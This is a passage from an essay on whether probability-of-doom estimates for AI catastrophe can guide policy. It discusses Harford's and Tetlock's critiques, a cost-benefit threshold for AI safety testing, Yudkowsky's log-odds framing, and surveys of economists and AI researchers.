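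Harford's complaint draws on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the March study. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict measurable outcomes with a fixed date, then checking who was right. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that way. Harford was kinder to a newer project of Tetlock's, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which leading AI models forecast smaller disasters as well as large ones. People will at least be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters. The models' forecasts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5 percent, but the models were trained on human writing about the subject, so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on human opinion.

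He also argued that even an accurate number can be useless. A mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power in great detail, without asking whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. By the same reasoning, two people who agree on a p(doom) of 10 percent may need completely different policies if one fears a terrorist with a virus and the other fears an AI that seizes control.

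The usual reply is that refusing to name a number doesn't remove the need to decide. Suppose a safety test for new AI models would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The test is worth its cost if

*p* × ½ × 10,000 > 1

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the test and the amounts are in billions. That means any *p* above 1 in 5,000. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the test is acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not any minister has ever said "p(doom)". As with Jones's threshold for safety spending, 5 and 50 percent lead to the same decision.

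I think this reply works against anyone who treats the lack of a good estimate as a reason to do nothing.

Harford wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI, including how to stop it killing everyone, and doubts only that trading estimates is a good way to begin. The calculation also requires knowing how much the test reduces the risk, which is just as hard to estimate as *p*.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further than Harford. It argues that a government must justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models, with reasons people can examine, and shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good objection to a law supported only by someone's estimate of a 10 percent risk. But people who fear AI could also reasonably reject being exposed to the risk, so the principle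 does not automatically favour leaving AI companies alone.

Some people who warn about AI risk also dislike p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* corrects the impression that Yudkowsky started the fashion for quoting it. He had urged people to work for changes in the log-odds of survival, and pointed out that he never gave an absolute number. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, so doubling them raises a 1 percent chance of survival to about 2 percent, a 50 percent chance to 67 and a 90 percent chance to 95. Researchers can aim to double the odds without knowing the current chance of survival. Anyone deciding how much to pay for that improvement still needs a rough estimate of it, because doubling the odds adds about 1 percentage point if the chance is 1 percent and 17 if it is 50 percent.

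### The question economists have not answered

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of leading economists, and has asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment. In September 2026 its columnist Duncan Weldon opened a piece for Clark Center Forum with p(doom), noted that cynics saw why AI companies might talk up their technology before selling shares, and then asked whether those shares were overpriced. He worried that so much investment in one industry could endanger the whole economy. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to rise from 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028, which is within the range of earlier technology booms. Weldon's shift from p(doom) to the danger of a stock-market crash is understandable, because economists have data on such booms, but the two dangers are different.

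No representative survey appears to have asked economists for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so neither side in this dispute can cite a figure for them. Katja Grace and colleagues did ask 2,778 AI researchers similar questions, and between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

A useful survey must define the outcome carefully. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts from many fields judged each of 24 risks more than 5 percent likely to have catastrophic results, even with practical precautions. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 percent. But the list includes inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, so this figure is not a p(doom)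 and can't be compared with the other panel's 2 percent.

The survey should also be short, since economists are more likely to spend five minutes on it than eight hours. It could have separate questions for each premise. Economists have no special knowledge of whether an AI's goals match its makers' intentions, but they do study how firms behave when a rival is about to overtake them and how quickly governments respond to a new danger.
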